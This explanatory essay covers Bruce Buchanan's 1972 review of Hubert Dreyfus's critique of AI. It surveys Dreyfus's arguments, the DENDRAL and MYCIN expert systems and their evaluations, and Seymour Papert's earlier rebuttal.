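# Bruce Buchanan's 1972 Review of Hubert Dreyfus's What Computers Can't Do

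## What did Dreyfus argue, and who was Buchanan?

In November 1972 Bruce Buchanan, a researcher at Stanford University, wrote a 14-page review of *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), in which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field of artificial intelligence. Stanford issued the review as AI memo AIM-181. Dreyfus argued that AI research had stalled because researchers had inherited a mistaken picture of the mind from two thousand years of philosophy. Buchanan had a doctorate in philosophy and built AI programs for a living.

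### Artificial intelligence before 1972

Nearly all the work Dreyfus considered is now called symbolic AI, the approach that builds intelligent programs from explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon pioneered it at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. By 1957 their Logic Theorist had proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic. It was a heuristic program, meaning that it used rules of thumb to narrow its search for a solution instead of trying every possibility. Newell and Simon had noticed that students doing logic problems use such rules, such as "try to replace a longer expression with a shorter one", which often helps but not always.

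Newell and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), compared its current state with its goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. They explained the idea with the example of a parent who wants to get a son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce. The car won't start because it needs a battery, a repair shop has batteries, and the parent continues in this way through further subproblems.

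Researchers wrote such programs for two different reasons. Cognitive simulation aims to make a computer solve problems by the steps that people seem to use, so Newell and Simon recorded people thinking aloud and compared the transcript with the machine's record of its own steps. A performance program is judged by how well it does a task, whether or not it works as people do. Dreyfus reserves the term "AI" for this second kind of work, and his main examples come from Marvin Minsky's students at MIT, such as Thomas Evans's program for the geometric analogy puzzles in intelligence tests. The difference matters for judging Dreyfus because evidence that people don't think like computers counts directly against cognitive simulation, but it takes a further argument to count against performance programs.

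### The 1965 paper

The critique began as an informal talk at RAND in August 1964. The written version, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), measured progress against predictions Simon had made in 1957. Simon had said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics took seriously, and that most psychological theories would take the form of programs. Dreyfus examined four fields. Pattern recognition had started late and soon stalled, but game playing, problem solving and translation had each had a striking early success and then run into unexpected trouble. The title compares this pattern to alchemy. Alchemists got quicksilver out of what looked like dirt, and that success kept them trying for centuries to turn lead into gold by methods that could never do it.

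Dreyfus explained this by arguing that people handle information in three ways that the programs left out. He called one of them fringe consciousness, a marginal awareness of things outside one's attention that still affect what one notices. His example is a chess player who remarks that an opponent's rook is undefended and only then starts working through moves and replies. In Dreyfus's view, cues from all over the board drew the player's attention to that area without a piece-by-piece check. Simon's camp could answer that the player had searched unconsciously. Dreyfus asked why, if the unconscious search is so fast and accurate, the player breaks it off at the rook and continues slowly and consciously. This is a fair difficulty for the view that chess thinking is entirely heuristic search, but less of one for the view that the noticing is itself some other kind of computation. A few transcripts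 of people thinking aloud are not enough to show which view is right.

Dreyfus drew his point about telling the essential from the accidental from the work on GPS. Newell and Simon had compared the program with a student working on the same logic problem. Unlike GPS, the student sometimes went back to correct an earlier step after seeing that the next one would undo it. To get something closer to human planning, Newell, Shaw and Simon divided the twelve operations of the logic into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus pointed out that the programmers had made this division themselves before the program started, so the insight was theirs and the program did only the work that remained.

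Dreyfus also pointed to people's tolerance of ambiguity. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at a bomb test site, and neither hearer needs an exact distance. Dreyfus drew on Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation and lost hope in it. Bar-Hillel's example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a little boy who finds his toy box. Any reader takes the pen for a playpen, because readers know roughly how big boxes and pens are, and Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless to supply a machine with all the knowledge of this kind that people have.

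Dreyfus used these abilities to work out which tasks programs could do. He argued that they could handle rote association and simple formal problems such as noughts and crosses, but could only partly handle complex formal problems such as chess, and could not handle everyday activity, including the use of ordinary language. He recommended that people and computers work together, each doing what they do well. He thought further progress would need a different kind of machine, and that the brain was the only existing model for one.

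### The record of research, 1957 to 1967

The book keeps most of this and builds a philosophical argument around it. Part I updates the record. Five US government agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation in ten years, and in 1966 a report for the National Academy of Sciences found no prospect of useful machine translation. Newell and a colleague retired GPS in 1967, partly because the program was so large that it used up the computer's memory. Ross Quillian's program for storing the meanings of words held 50 or 60 definitions, and nobody knew how it would behave with more. An MIT chess program had beaten Dreyfus, who calls himself a rank amateur, but fourteen years after Simon's prediction he rated the best machine as a class C club player.

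A record like this shows that some methods had stopped making progress, but that would be expected whether the problem was impossible or merely very hard. Dreyfus partly concedes this, writing that only experiment can show how much more progress faster machines and cleverer heuristics will bring. But he also thinks the researchers' confidence must have come from something other than their results, and in Part II he tries to identify the source. In his 1965 paper he had blamed a single "associationist assumption", but in the book he identifies four assumptions.

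### The four assumptions

The biological assumption is that at some level, probably that of the neurons, the brain works by discrete steps, like a set of on/off switches. Dreyfus treats this as a question of fact and thinks the evidence was against it. If a neuron's firing rate carries the message, and no single pulse stands for anything, then the brain is closer to an analogue device, which works with continuous quantities as a slide rule does. He adds that even a digital brain would not have helped his opponents much. It might be a huge net of randomly connected neurons, and although a digital computer could simulate such a net, the simulation would not be a heuristic program. This passing remark shows that his target is narrower than his title suggests. Much of the time he is arguing against a style of programming, but he draws conclusions about digital computers in general.

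The psychological assumption, on which cognitive simulation depends, is that the mind processes bits of information by following formal rules, so the student with the logic problem is running something like GPS without knowing it. Dreyfus answers that we can use calculations to describe a process that does not itself involve calculating. The planets, for example, do not solve differential equations to stay in their orbits. The evidence from transcripts came from games and puzzles, where people can most easily report their steps, and even there the programs matched the transcripts only in places.

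Performance programs need only a weaker assumption, the epistemological one. It holds that even if people follow no rules, someone could find rules that describe all their orderly behavior, and a computer could use those rules to reproduce it. For example, a cyclist keeps upright by shifting weight. A physicist can describe the result as riding in a series of curves, each with a curvature inversely proportional to the square of the speed, though cyclists don't think of it that way. Dreyfus attacks both halves of the assumption. Physics gives laws for bodies in motion, but nobody proposed to make a machine converse by computing how a speaker's tongue moves. Linguists had found rules for which sentences are grammatical, but those rules don't cover how a speaker uses a sentence in a particular situation. If two people are discussing a promising author and one says "the idea is in the pen," the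 other notices that the phrase is odd but still understands it. Dreyfus thinks a program would have to guess unless it already had a rule for the case.

The ontological assumption is that everything in the world that matters for intelligent behaviour breaks down into separate facts, each independent of the others and of any situation. Minsky assumed something like this when he estimated that a machine would need about a hundred thousand elements of knowledge to cope with ordinary life, and perhaps a million to be very intelligent. John McCarthy, who directed AI research at Stanford, assumed it when he defined a situation as the complete state of affairs at an instant. Dreyfus takes up McCarthy's own example, being at home, and argues that a list of physical positions can't settle whether someone is at home. A man can be at home while out in the backyard, and he can stand inside a house he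 owns but not yet be at home there because the furniture hasn't come.

### From the assumptions to a limit

Dreyfus then uses two regresses to argue that computers are limited. If all orderly behaviour follows rules, someone applying a rule needs another rule to know when it applies, and so on. Dreyfus, following Wittgenstein, holds that people escape this regress because at some point the situation makes the application obvious. A computer is not in a situation, so its chain of rules can end only in data that need no interpretation. The epistemological assumption therefore depends on the ontological one.

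Dreyfus questions whether data can have a meaning independent of their setting. A knife on a table means one thing in a kitchen, another in an operating theatre and another in a fight. To interpret the knife, a program must first recognise the setting from its features, but which features count depends on a wider setting. Either this regress never ends, or it ends at an outermost context, the whole human form of life, which a programmer would have to spell out from the beginning. Dreyfus borrows an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which a machine is picking horses and a jockey's mother died yesterday. Any punter who hears of the death sees that it bears on the race. The machine may have stored the fact that people often do badly after a death in the family, but no one would have thought to file it under horse racing, and searching through everything that might be relevant would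 never end.

Dreyfus calls his arguments of principle conditional, so this is not quite a proof of impossibility. The regress would stop at any features that kept the same meaning and relevance in every situation, and he denies that such features exist on the ground that nobody had found one. His case is also against programs that start out with a finished adult intelligence. He doubts that a computer could learn like a child, starting with a few fixed responses and working its way up, but he does not rule it out.

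Dreyfus also admits that a digital computer could in principle solve the physical equations that govern a nervous system. He objects that it would then be processing facts about chemistry rather than what the person was thinking about. He also objects that the calculation might be too big for any possible machine, citing H. J. Bremermann's limit of about 2 × 10<sup>47</sup> bits per second for each gram of a computer's mass. That limit is so high that it mainly constrains searches whose size grows exponentially. Dreyfus doesn't estimate how much computation simulating a brain would take, so the limit gives his objection little support.

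### The body, the situation and human needs

In Part III, Dreyfus uses phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, to describe what people are doing if they are not running through rules and facts. He draws mostly on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, but also on Wittgenstein and others. He admits that his account is vaguer than the theories he wants to replace and does not explain behaviour in the way a scientific theory would.

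Dreyfus thinks that people grasp a whole before its parts, and that doing so is a bodily skill, a readiness to cope with what comes next. The notes of a melody, for example, sound as they do because they belong to the melody, and a listener does not recognise it by identifying the notes and then adding them up. The skill can pass from one sense or limb to another, so a person can feel that a surface is rough with a hand or a foot, and in a way even see it. A blind man with a cane attends to the kerb at the far end and hardly notices the pressure in his palm.

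Dreyfus argued that a person is already in a situation before any fact stands out. A chess player doesn't consider how much the pieces weigh and never had to rule the weight out as irrelevant, although it might matter to a manufacturer of chess sets. So behaviour can be orderly without a complete set of rules, much as traffic regulations keep the streets usable without prescribing every driver's every movement.

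Dreyfus argues that human needs structure the situation, and he distinguishes these needs from the goals a programmer can write down. People often don't know what they need until they get it. A man who falls in love did not need that particular woman beforehand, but afterwards he does, and he sees his earlier life as having lacked her. A machine with a fixed table of objectives has nothing that becomes definite in this way. This is probably the most speculative part of the book. It describes some human lives well, but that falls far short of showing that nothing could understand a sentence or read a page of handwriting without needs of this kind.

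Dreyfus says he sees no reason in principle why someone could not construct an artificial embodied agent from components sufficiently like those of a human being. He questions whether a digital computer would be enough. He says he is criticising the philosophical assumptions of Simon, Minsky and their colleagues. He does not dismiss their technical work, and he grants that performance programs would probably have practical uses, for example in exploring other planets.

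### Bruce Buchanan

Buchanan was one of the few people in AI with the philosophical training to answer this argument. According to the IT History Society, he earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Ohio Wesleyan University in 1961, then a master's and a doctorate in philosophy from Michigan State, completing the doctorate in 1966. He then went to Stanford, where in 1972 he was on the research side of the computer science department. The adjunct professorship he held there later in the decade was a term appointment that depended on project money.

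The project was DENDRAL, a joint effort of Stanford's computer science, chemistry and genetics departments to work out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory data. *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, by Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, presents it as an attempt to extend AI techniques to scientific inference. Buchanan kept a connection to philosophy, and later became professor of computer science, philosophy and medicine at the University of Pittsburgh. *Bruce Buchanan's Home Page* refers readers to his essay "Artificial Intelligence as an Experimental Science" for his general view of AI research.

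## What did Buchanan's review say, and do its objections hold?

In the abstract of his review, Buchanan calls the philosophical content of Dreyfus's book interesting but its attack on AI research "not well reasoned". This account of the review relies on that abstract, which doesn't include his reasons. The objections discussed below are all relevant to his verdict, but none can be attributed to him.

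The review is number 181 in the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence Memos* (1979), a catalogue of the laboratory's reports. *Computing Reviews* published a review by Buchanan under the same title in January 1973. The catalogue also lists his 1966 doctoral thesis, *Logics of Scientific Discovery*, though it gives the university as Berkeley instead of Michigan State. Buchanan was still writing philosophy himself when he called the philosophy interesting, having published a paper with C. W. Churchman on the philosophical problems of designing inductive systems in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in 1969.

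Buchanan's verdict makes sense only if Dreyfus's philosophy can be separated from his attack on AI. Some of it can. For example, someone could agree that a chess player notices an undefended rook before calculating anything, and still think a program could play well by calculating. The regress of contexts is harder to separate, because if no fact has a fixed relevance outside a situation, any program that starts from a store of facts faces a serious problem.

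### Past failures and different methods

One obvious objection is that Dreyfus inferred impossibility from failure. His best reply is that he argued for a limit separately, from the regresses.

That reply only partly works. Dreyfus denied that anything could stop the regress of contexts on the grounds that nobody had found a feature with a fixed meaning, which is also an inference from failure.

Another objection is that a program need not work as people do. This limits what Dreyfus's descriptions of human experience can prove. The MIT chess program beat Dreyfus, whether or not it had anything like his marginal awareness of the board. Buchanan distinguished cognitive simulations from performance programs in his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), but that doesn't show that he used the distinction against Dreyfus four years earlier.

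Dreyfus could answer that chess is a special case because its rules determine in advance which facts matter, and nothing does this for a conversation. I think this is a good answer, but it relies on a description of how people handle conversation, which can't rule out that a program could do it by a method people don't use.

### Work after 1967

Dreyfus dated his survey of research 1957 to 1967, so his 1972 book left out most of the previous five years, though his rating of the best chess machine dates from about 1971. Researchers did a good deal in those years. The Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory issued 58 memos up to the end of 1967 and another 122 before it issued Buchanan's review. The number of memos is a poor measure of progress, and many of these concern matters Dreyfus didn't discuss, such as how to prove a program correct. But some dealt directly with his subjects. Roger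 Schank wrote about a conceptual parser for natural language in December 1968, and Yorick Wilks wrote about an AI approach to machine translation in February 1972, though Wilks's memo probably came too late for the book.

A related complaint is that Dreyfus dwelt on early machine translation. The contents pages give this some support. His first chapter, on 1957 to 1962, opens with translation before covering problem solving and pattern recognition. In the 1992 edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, that chapter is 39 pages long, while the chapter on 1962 to 1967 is only 19. But translation is one of several subjects, and the second chapter is about programs meant to deal with meaning.

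Dreyfus's best defence is that the later programs relied on the same assumptions, so the argument of Part II covers them too. But that argument depends partly on what nobody had yet managed to do, so the dates of his examples matter. In a letter to The New York Review of Books answering a review by the philosopher Bernard Williams, Dreyfus treated how "clever" current computers were as an empirical question, which he thought the two of them could settle even if they couldn't settle the philosophy. By that standard, Buchanan's complaint about dates holds against Dreyfus's survey, and it weakens his argument for a limit without refuting it.

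### SHRDLU and limited domains

The program most often cited against Dreyfus was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970. A user typed English sentences about toy blocks on a simulated table, and the program answered questions and moved the blocks with a simulated arm. It could work out what the word "it" referred to from the earlier conversation and explain its moves. The program went far beyond word-by-word translation because it used grammar, meaning and the state of the table together.

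Dreyfus replied in a new introduction to the 1979 revised edition. He argued that Winograd's program SHRDLU succeeded because Winograd had chosen a domain in which a short list of facts, such as each block's shape, colour and position, covered everything that could matter. Dreyfus denied that researchers could build up everyday understanding by joining many such domains together. Buying a toy, for instance, involves money, ownership and what children like, and understanding each of these requires knowing about the rest of human life.

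This is a strong reply to anyone who took SHRDLU as evidence that general understanding was close. But it doesn't excuse the gap in the 1972 book, which Dreyfus filled only seven years later. A critic can also call any success limited after the fact, so a fairer test is what happened when researchers tried to widen a domain.

Several Stanford theses from the autumn of 1972 bear on this, though they appeared too late for Dreyfus to use them. Aharon Gill's programs used a camera to guide a mechanical hand, but only with simple flat-sided objects. Gerald Agin's programs described rings, cones and snake-like shapes completely, and could divide a doll into parts and describe most of them. Ruzena Bajcsy worked on outdoor scenes with grass, trees, water and clouds. She got better results by forming a hypothesis about a scene and then checking it than she had from an earlier attempt at pattern recognition,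 and she found that this approach mattered more for complex scenes than for scenes of blocks.

Bajcsy's result partly supports both sides. Dreyfus was right that success with blocks would not simply carry over to outdoor scenes. But Bajcsy responded by changing the method, and her new program still used an explicit, if simple, model of the world.

### The philosophical content

Some of the difficulties that interested Dreyfus were already research problems at Stanford. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wrote a memo on philosophical problems in AI in November 1968, and Hayes wrote another in November 1971 on the frame problem, which is how a program can represent what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unaffected fact. For example, moving a block changes its position but not its colour, and a person never has to consider the colour.

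The frame problem is narrower than Dreyfus's worry about relevance, because it concerns the effects of actions rather than the meaning of a whole situation. But both are about how to avoid checking an endless list of facts. A researcher could therefore find Dreyfus's philosophy useful as a description of unsolved problems and still reject his conclusion that programs built from explicit facts would never solve them.

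## Did heuristic programs and expert systems answer Dreyfus?

The best evidence for building programs out of explicit facts came from Buchanan's own project, DENDRAL, which began in 1965. The program used a large store of chemical knowledge to narrow its search for the structure of a molecule. Joshua Lederberg, who developed it with the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, calls it "an exemplar of expert systems" in *How DENDRAL was conceived and born*. An expert system applies a specialist's knowledge, written as rules, to problems in one narrow field.

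### How DENDRAL worked

A chemist who wants to identify a compound can put a sample into a mass spectrometer. The instrument bombards the molecules with electrons, which break many of them into fragments, and records how many fragments of each mass turn up in a chart called a mass spectrum. DENDRAL took the spectrum and the molecular formula as input. The formula gives the number of atoms of each element but not how they join together.

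Buchanan and colleagues describe three stages. First, a planner went through a list of functional groups, which are characteristic clusters of atoms, and checked the spectrum for the peaks each one tends to produce. It put groups that might be present on a "Goodlist" and those the data ruled out on a "Badlist".

A generator then listed every chemically plausible structure that fitted the formula and both lists. It treated each Goodlist group as a single "super atom", so it never built structures that broke the group up. Its algorithm guaranteed a complete list with no duplicates, though at first only for molecules without rings.

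Finally, a predictor generated the spectrum each candidate should give. It applied rules about which bonds were likely to break, first to the whole molecule and then to the pieces. The program threw out any candidate whose predicted spectrum conflicted with the real one and ranked the rest by how well they matched. Gustav Schroll, a chemist on the project, later added a second predictor for nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), another laboratory technique, so that the program could check its answers against independent data.

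A made-up example shows the reasoning. The formula C<sub>4</sub>H<sub>10</sub>O has seven possible structures. Four are alcohols, in which the oxygen carries a hydrogen atom, and three are ethers, in which the oxygen links two carbon groups. Suppose the chemist already knows that the sample is an ether. That leaves diethyl ether, methyl propyl ether and methyl isopropyl ether.

The whole molecule has a mass of 74. An ether tends to break between the carbon attached to the oxygen and the next carbon. In methyl propyl ether, this break removes an ethyl group of mass 29 and leaves a fragment of mass 45. In the other two ethers, it removes a methyl group of mass 15 and leaves a fragment of mass 59. A dominant peak at 45 therefore points to methyl propyl ether. The order of the steps matters because one of the alcohols, 2-butanol, also has its strongest peak at 45.

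A person can work through seven structures without a computer, but the number rises steeply with the size of the molecule. With ten carbons instead of four, there are 989 structures. The project's published results for amines, which contain nitrogen, include a compound with twenty carbons and 14,715,813 possible structures. The planner's rules of thumb for reading the mass spectrum cut these to 1,284,792. When the program also used NMR data to tell how many methyl groups the molecule had, only the correct structure remained. The rules of thumb eliminated most of the candidates in this case, but the second, proportionally larger cut depended on having another instrument.

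### DENDRAL against chemists

Buchanan and colleagues also compared the program with graduate students and a postdoctoral fellow. On one problem, the program found the correct structure. One student gave two possible structures and another gave four, and both sets included the correct one, but the postdoctoral fellow missed it. On another problem, the program failed, while the postdoctoral fellow narrowed the answer to two equally likely structures. The program took roughly two to five minutes per problem, and the chemists took fifteen to forty.

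That contest is too small to rank anyone. The specialists who concluded that DENDRAL performed as well as graduate students and postdoctoral fellows were, by the paper's own account, sympathetic to it. But later evidence supports their conclusion. Earnest (1973), in *The First Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence Research at Stanford*, reports that the program matched or exceeded a postdoctoral chemist on some classes of compounds. By then an extended version could handle molecules with rings, and a related program had analysed mixtures of estrogenic steroids that chemists would normally have had to separate first.

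Earnest was editing his own laboratory's report, so outside opinion matters more. Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, wrote in *Nature* in February 1973 that DENDRAL outperformed postdoctoral chemists on certain classes of compounds. A laboratory in Copenhagen also adapted the program for its own use, but this is weaker evidence than usual that the program worked, because Schroll, who headed the laboratory, had helped to build it.

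### What Dreyfus made of it

The index of the 1972 book has no entry for DENDRAL, which is a little surprising, since Dreyfus quotes several times from a 1968 survey of AI by Feigenbaum, one of the project's leaders. The closest he comes to discussing it is a note on programs built for a single purpose, such as designing motors. He says these are not clear successes until someone has shown that they compare well with human professionals and, where possible, with a program that does the same job without heuristics. He adds that in checkers, chess, logic and pattern recognition, programs without heuristics had always done at least as well as programs with them.

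Work on DENDRAL had begun the comparison with professionals by 1969. The comparison with non-heuristic programs is harder to apply, because DENDRAL was already partly non-heuristic: its generator could list every structure without heuristics. But for the twenty-carbon amine, at least, heuristics were no handicap, since a program that relied on the generator alone would have had to predict and compare more than fourteen million spectra.

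DENDRAL belongs with chess in Dreyfus's category of complex formal problems, where the rules are explicit but there are too many possibilities to try them all. He expected heuristic programs to run into trouble on such problems eventually. Their rules of thumb came from watching people, and he thought people could use them only because they already had a sense of the whole situation. But he also wrote that how far the programs would get first was an empirical question. DENDRAL's success therefore doesn't contradict his theory, but it counts against his conclusion that the programs were near their limit. He based that conclusion on stalled work on chess, theorem proving, translation and the General Problem Solver, and his survey should have included DENDRAL, which was still improving after seven years.

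DENDRAL is much weaker evidence against Dreyfus's claim about everyday understanding. The rules of chemical bonding fix in advance which structures are possible, and the program's input is a list of masses and quantities. The chemist's personal life can't turn out to be relevant, whereas a jockey's bereavement can affect a race. DENDRAL never had to work out what sort of situation it was in, which Dreyfus thought no program could do.

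Dreyfus could also have repeated his complaint about the General Problem Solver, that the programmers had supplied the insight before the program started. He quotes Feigenbaum's remark that choosing how to represent a problem is the human programmer's job and "a creative act". For DENDRAL, Lederberg had made that choice by devising a way to write molecules as branching trees. This is a fair point about who deserves credit, but it has little bearing on how well a performance program works.

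The project's next program, Meta-DENDRAL, was more relevant to the dispute because it was meant to discover the rules of fragmentation for itself. Dreyfus had classed the discovery of scientific laws from data as partly a formal problem and partly an everyday, informal one. Earnest reports that Meta-DENDRAL's early parts had already inferred a theory for one class of molecules. This was a step beyond applying rules that a chemist had supplied, though people had still decided what kinds of fact could appear in a rule. Dreyfus later accepted that DENDRAL and its medical successor, MYCIN, performed impressively in their narrow areas, but he denied that they had captured what experts know.

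### MYCIN

MYCIN, which became the standard example of an expert system, advised doctors on which antibiotics to give for serious infections. Buchanan worked on it, but his review could not have relied on its results, because Edward Shortliffe's thesis on the program is dated October 1974, almost two years after the review.

MYCIN held several hundred rules. A typical one stated that if an organism was rod-shaped, gram-negative (a result from a standard laboratory stain) and able to grow without oxygen, there was suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that it was *Bacteroides*. The program worked backwards from its goal. To find out whether an organism was *Bacteroides*, it looked for rules with that conclusion and then checked whether their conditions were met, asking the doctor if necessary.

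When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths *a* and *b*, MYCIN combined them as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*). For example, strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.8. Each new piece of supporting evidence closed part of the remaining gap to certainty. The strengths were experts' estimates, not measured probabilities, so the reliability of the result depended on the experts' judgement.

Victor Yu, Buchanan and colleagues tested MYCIN in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979). They collected ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases: one from MYCIN, eight from people at Stanford who read a summary of the case, and the treatment the patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that any came from a computer. Each prescriber could earn up to 80 ratings of "acceptable".

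| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (out of 80) |
|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 |
| Five infectious-disease specialists | 50, 48, 46, 44 and 34 |
| Research fellow in infectious diseases | 48 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 |
| Resident (a doctor in training) | 36 |
| Medical student | 24 |

MYCIN came first by only two ratings, so the safest conclusion is that it was level with the better specialists. The judges rejected about a third of its prescriptions and a larger share of the specialists', so experts evidently disagreed a good deal about how to treat these patients. Because the judges didn't know the source of each prescription, neither enthusiasm for computers nor dislike of them can explain the result. This makes it much better evidence than DENDRAL's contest with the students.

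However, the test left out much of a doctor's work. A person had already examined each patient, decided which findings mattered and put them into terms the program could use. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), John McCarthy showed what could go wrong outside those terms. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would have died of the diarrhoea long before then. A doctor using the program would know to treat the diarrhoea as well. The example closely fits Dreyfus's view of limited domains, because MYCIN's rules worked only when someone who understood the wider situation applied them.

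### *Mind over Machine*

Dreyfus's fullest reply to expert systems was *Mind over Machine* (1986), written with his brother Stuart, a specialist in operations research. Brey (2001) ranks it among Dreyfus's important contributions to the debate. Most of the earlier argument had concerned common knowledge. In this book, the brothers argued that specialists' skill in a narrow field is not a matter of rules either.

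They described five stages in learning a skill. A novice driver follows rules that need no sense of the situation, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An advanced beginner also notices things that are hard to define, such as the sound of a straining engine. A competent driver chooses a goal and plans how to reach it. A proficient driver sees at once that the car is going too fast for a wet bend, but still has to decide what to do about it. An expert eases off without having to decide. On this account, experts have stopped using the rules, rather than learned to run through them faster, and respond to a new situation based on its resemblance to ones they have met before.

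To support this, the brothers asked Julio Kaplan, an international master, to play chess at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This is good evidence that strong play doesn't depend on conscious calculation, but it doesn't rule out something like calculation going on unconsciously. Dreyfus had left the same gap in 1965 with his example of the undefended rook.

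The brothers concluded that if a programmer presses experts for their rules, the experts will go back to being beginners and recite rules they no longer use. They thought a program built from those rules might become competent but would not become expert.

DENDRAL's builders had run into something like this in 1969. Buchanan and colleagues called getting knowledge from the chemist one of their greatest bottlenecks, and published a condensed version of the sessions. In the first session, the chemist named three processes that dominate the spectra of ketones, a family of compounds. The programmer promised to add them to the program, knowing he would get them wrong. By the second session, the chemist had spent an evening reading published research and had remembered two more points. He could also see that the program was mishandling one of the original three processes. This was partly because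 the programmer had misunderstood it.

As the Dreyfus brothers would have predicted, the chemist couldn't just recite what he knew. But there was also a more ordinary cause, which was that mass spectrometry was a young subject and nobody had a tidy version of its theory to recite. Buchanan and colleagues compared it to the theory of good chess, a set of general principles full of special rules for the exceptions.

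The sessions also suggest an answer to the brothers. The chemist could find the rules by comparing the program's predictions with real spectra and saying what was wrong, rather than by looking into his own mind. Once the team had moved the planner's chemistry into a table, he could try many changes in an hour or two. Rules refined in this way may give the right answers even if they are nothing like the chemist's own thinking. This is the old distinction between simulating people and matching their performance, and it limits what the five stages can prove. Even if the brothers were right about how specialists think, MYCIN's score shows that a program built from rules could match specialists on at least one difficult task. Their case was stronger for skills such as driving, for which nobody in 1986 had a program of this kind to compare with an expert.

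### Systems that learn from data

Today's leading AI systems learn from huge amounts of data instead of running on rules written by experts, so their success does little to vindicate the method behind DENDRAL and MYCIN. It does count against Dreyfus's doubts about digital computers. He thought no program could manage everyday language, which is hard to reconcile with systems that now converse on almost any subject, though he left open the possibility that a machine might get there by learning. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) applies his criticism to these systems. It accepts that they have escaped the trap of explicit rules, but objects that they only calculate which words are relevant to one another and that nothing matters to them. This objection differs from the one Dreyfus made about performance, and better performance would not answer it.

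## How did other AI researchers answer Dreyfus?

Nearly five years before Buchanan's review, Seymour Papert answered Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), which went through Dreyfus's early papers in detail. Papert was a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, where Dreyfus was then teaching philosophy. According to Brey, Dreyfus had taken up the subject of AI because his students told him that computers had made his theories of knowledge obsolete.

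### Papert's memo

Papert subtitled his memo "A Budget of Fallacies" and marked it as a draft, not for distribution. It deals with the 1965 RAND paper and two articles from 1967. The tone is scornful. Papert writes that Dreyfus's facts are "almost always wrong", and that his own Aunt Agatha holds the same opinions about machines for more honest reasons. But he says he objects to Dreyfus's reasoning, not his conclusions, and several of Papert's arguments are good.

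Dreyfus had written that each word in a sentence is part of the context that helps to fix the meaning of the others, so a program would have to work out the meaning of every word before it could work out any. Papert replied with a pair of equations, *x* + *y* = 101 and *x* − *y* = 99. Each unknown depends on the other, so by Dreyfus's reasoning nobody could solve the equations, but adding them gives 2*x* = 200, so *x* is 100 and *y* is 1. Papert called the mistake the "unthinkable fallacy", which is to declare a procedure impossible because one can't think how to carry it out.

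He also pointed to working programs. Adolfo Guzman's program divided a line drawing into separate solid objects. A single T-shaped junction, where one edge runs into another, isn't enough to determine which of the three surrounding regions belong together, but the program combined many such clues to interpret the whole scene.

This resolves the circle as Dreyfus stated it. A program could even handle Bar-Hillel's box in the pen this way, by trying both meanings of "pen" and keeping the one in which the pen is big enough to hold a box. But the equations come with a complete list of unknowns and the relations between them, whereas in a conversation someone has to work out which facts to use. Dreyfus later remarked that in a James Bond film the book might well be in the fountain pen, so the usual sizes of books and pens would no longer show which kind of pen was meant. Papert's equations don't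 help with that. Papert conceded that ambiguity was a serious practical problem, and claimed only that Dreyfus had not explained it.

Papert also accused Dreyfus of comparing machines with an imaginary, superhuman person. In 1965 Dreyfus had argued that no machine could check everything that might affect a horse race, such as whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod. A machine that left some of these out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. Papert answered that any other human would too. He was right about the goldenrod, which few punters would think of either. The objection works less well against the example of the bereaved jockey in Dreyfus's book, because there the punter has already heard the news and sees at once why it matters, as ordinary people do.

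On chess, Papert cited a match he had arranged, in which Richard Greenblatt's program beat Dreyfus. If the program was a significant advance, he argued, Dreyfus had been wrong to say that computers were near their limit. If it was not significant, because it had not beaten the world champion, then the limit lay beyond what most people can do, and researchers who hoped for ordinary human competence were not deluding themselves. Dreyfus had protested that when he wrote that no program could play even amateur chess, he was describing the programs of the time. His wording supports him, although his claim has since been exaggerated. In a 2017 BBC interview quoted in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett said Dreyfus had claimed that computers would "never play good chess". But Dreyfus had also written that significant progress on problems like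 chess would have to wait for a different kind of computer, so Papert's argument still applied to him.

Papert also found an arithmetic mistake in Dreyfus's argument. Dreyfus had explained the strength of checkers programs by saying they could explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves. With only five legal moves at each turn, there are 5<sup>20</sup>, or about 95 trillion, twenty-move sequences. A machine that examined one every microsecond would need three years to choose a move. Dreyfus may have meant "twenty or fewer", but then his remark doesn't distinguish checkers from chess, which was its purpose.

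The most damaging part of the memo is about how Dreyfus used his sources, which anyone can check without taking a view on whether machines can think. Dreyfus cited the mathematician Norbert Wiener as claiming that chess programs could follow textbook play into the middle game, but left out the next sentence, in which Wiener admitted that when they go wrong "they will go very wrong and commit absurdities". Dreyfus also accused Simon of using a 1962 article to suggest that a champion program was close, without mentioning how weak Simon's own program was. Papert pointed out that the article described an experiment in which people followed written rules, and that Simon and his colleagues published a frank account of their program's weakness four months later.

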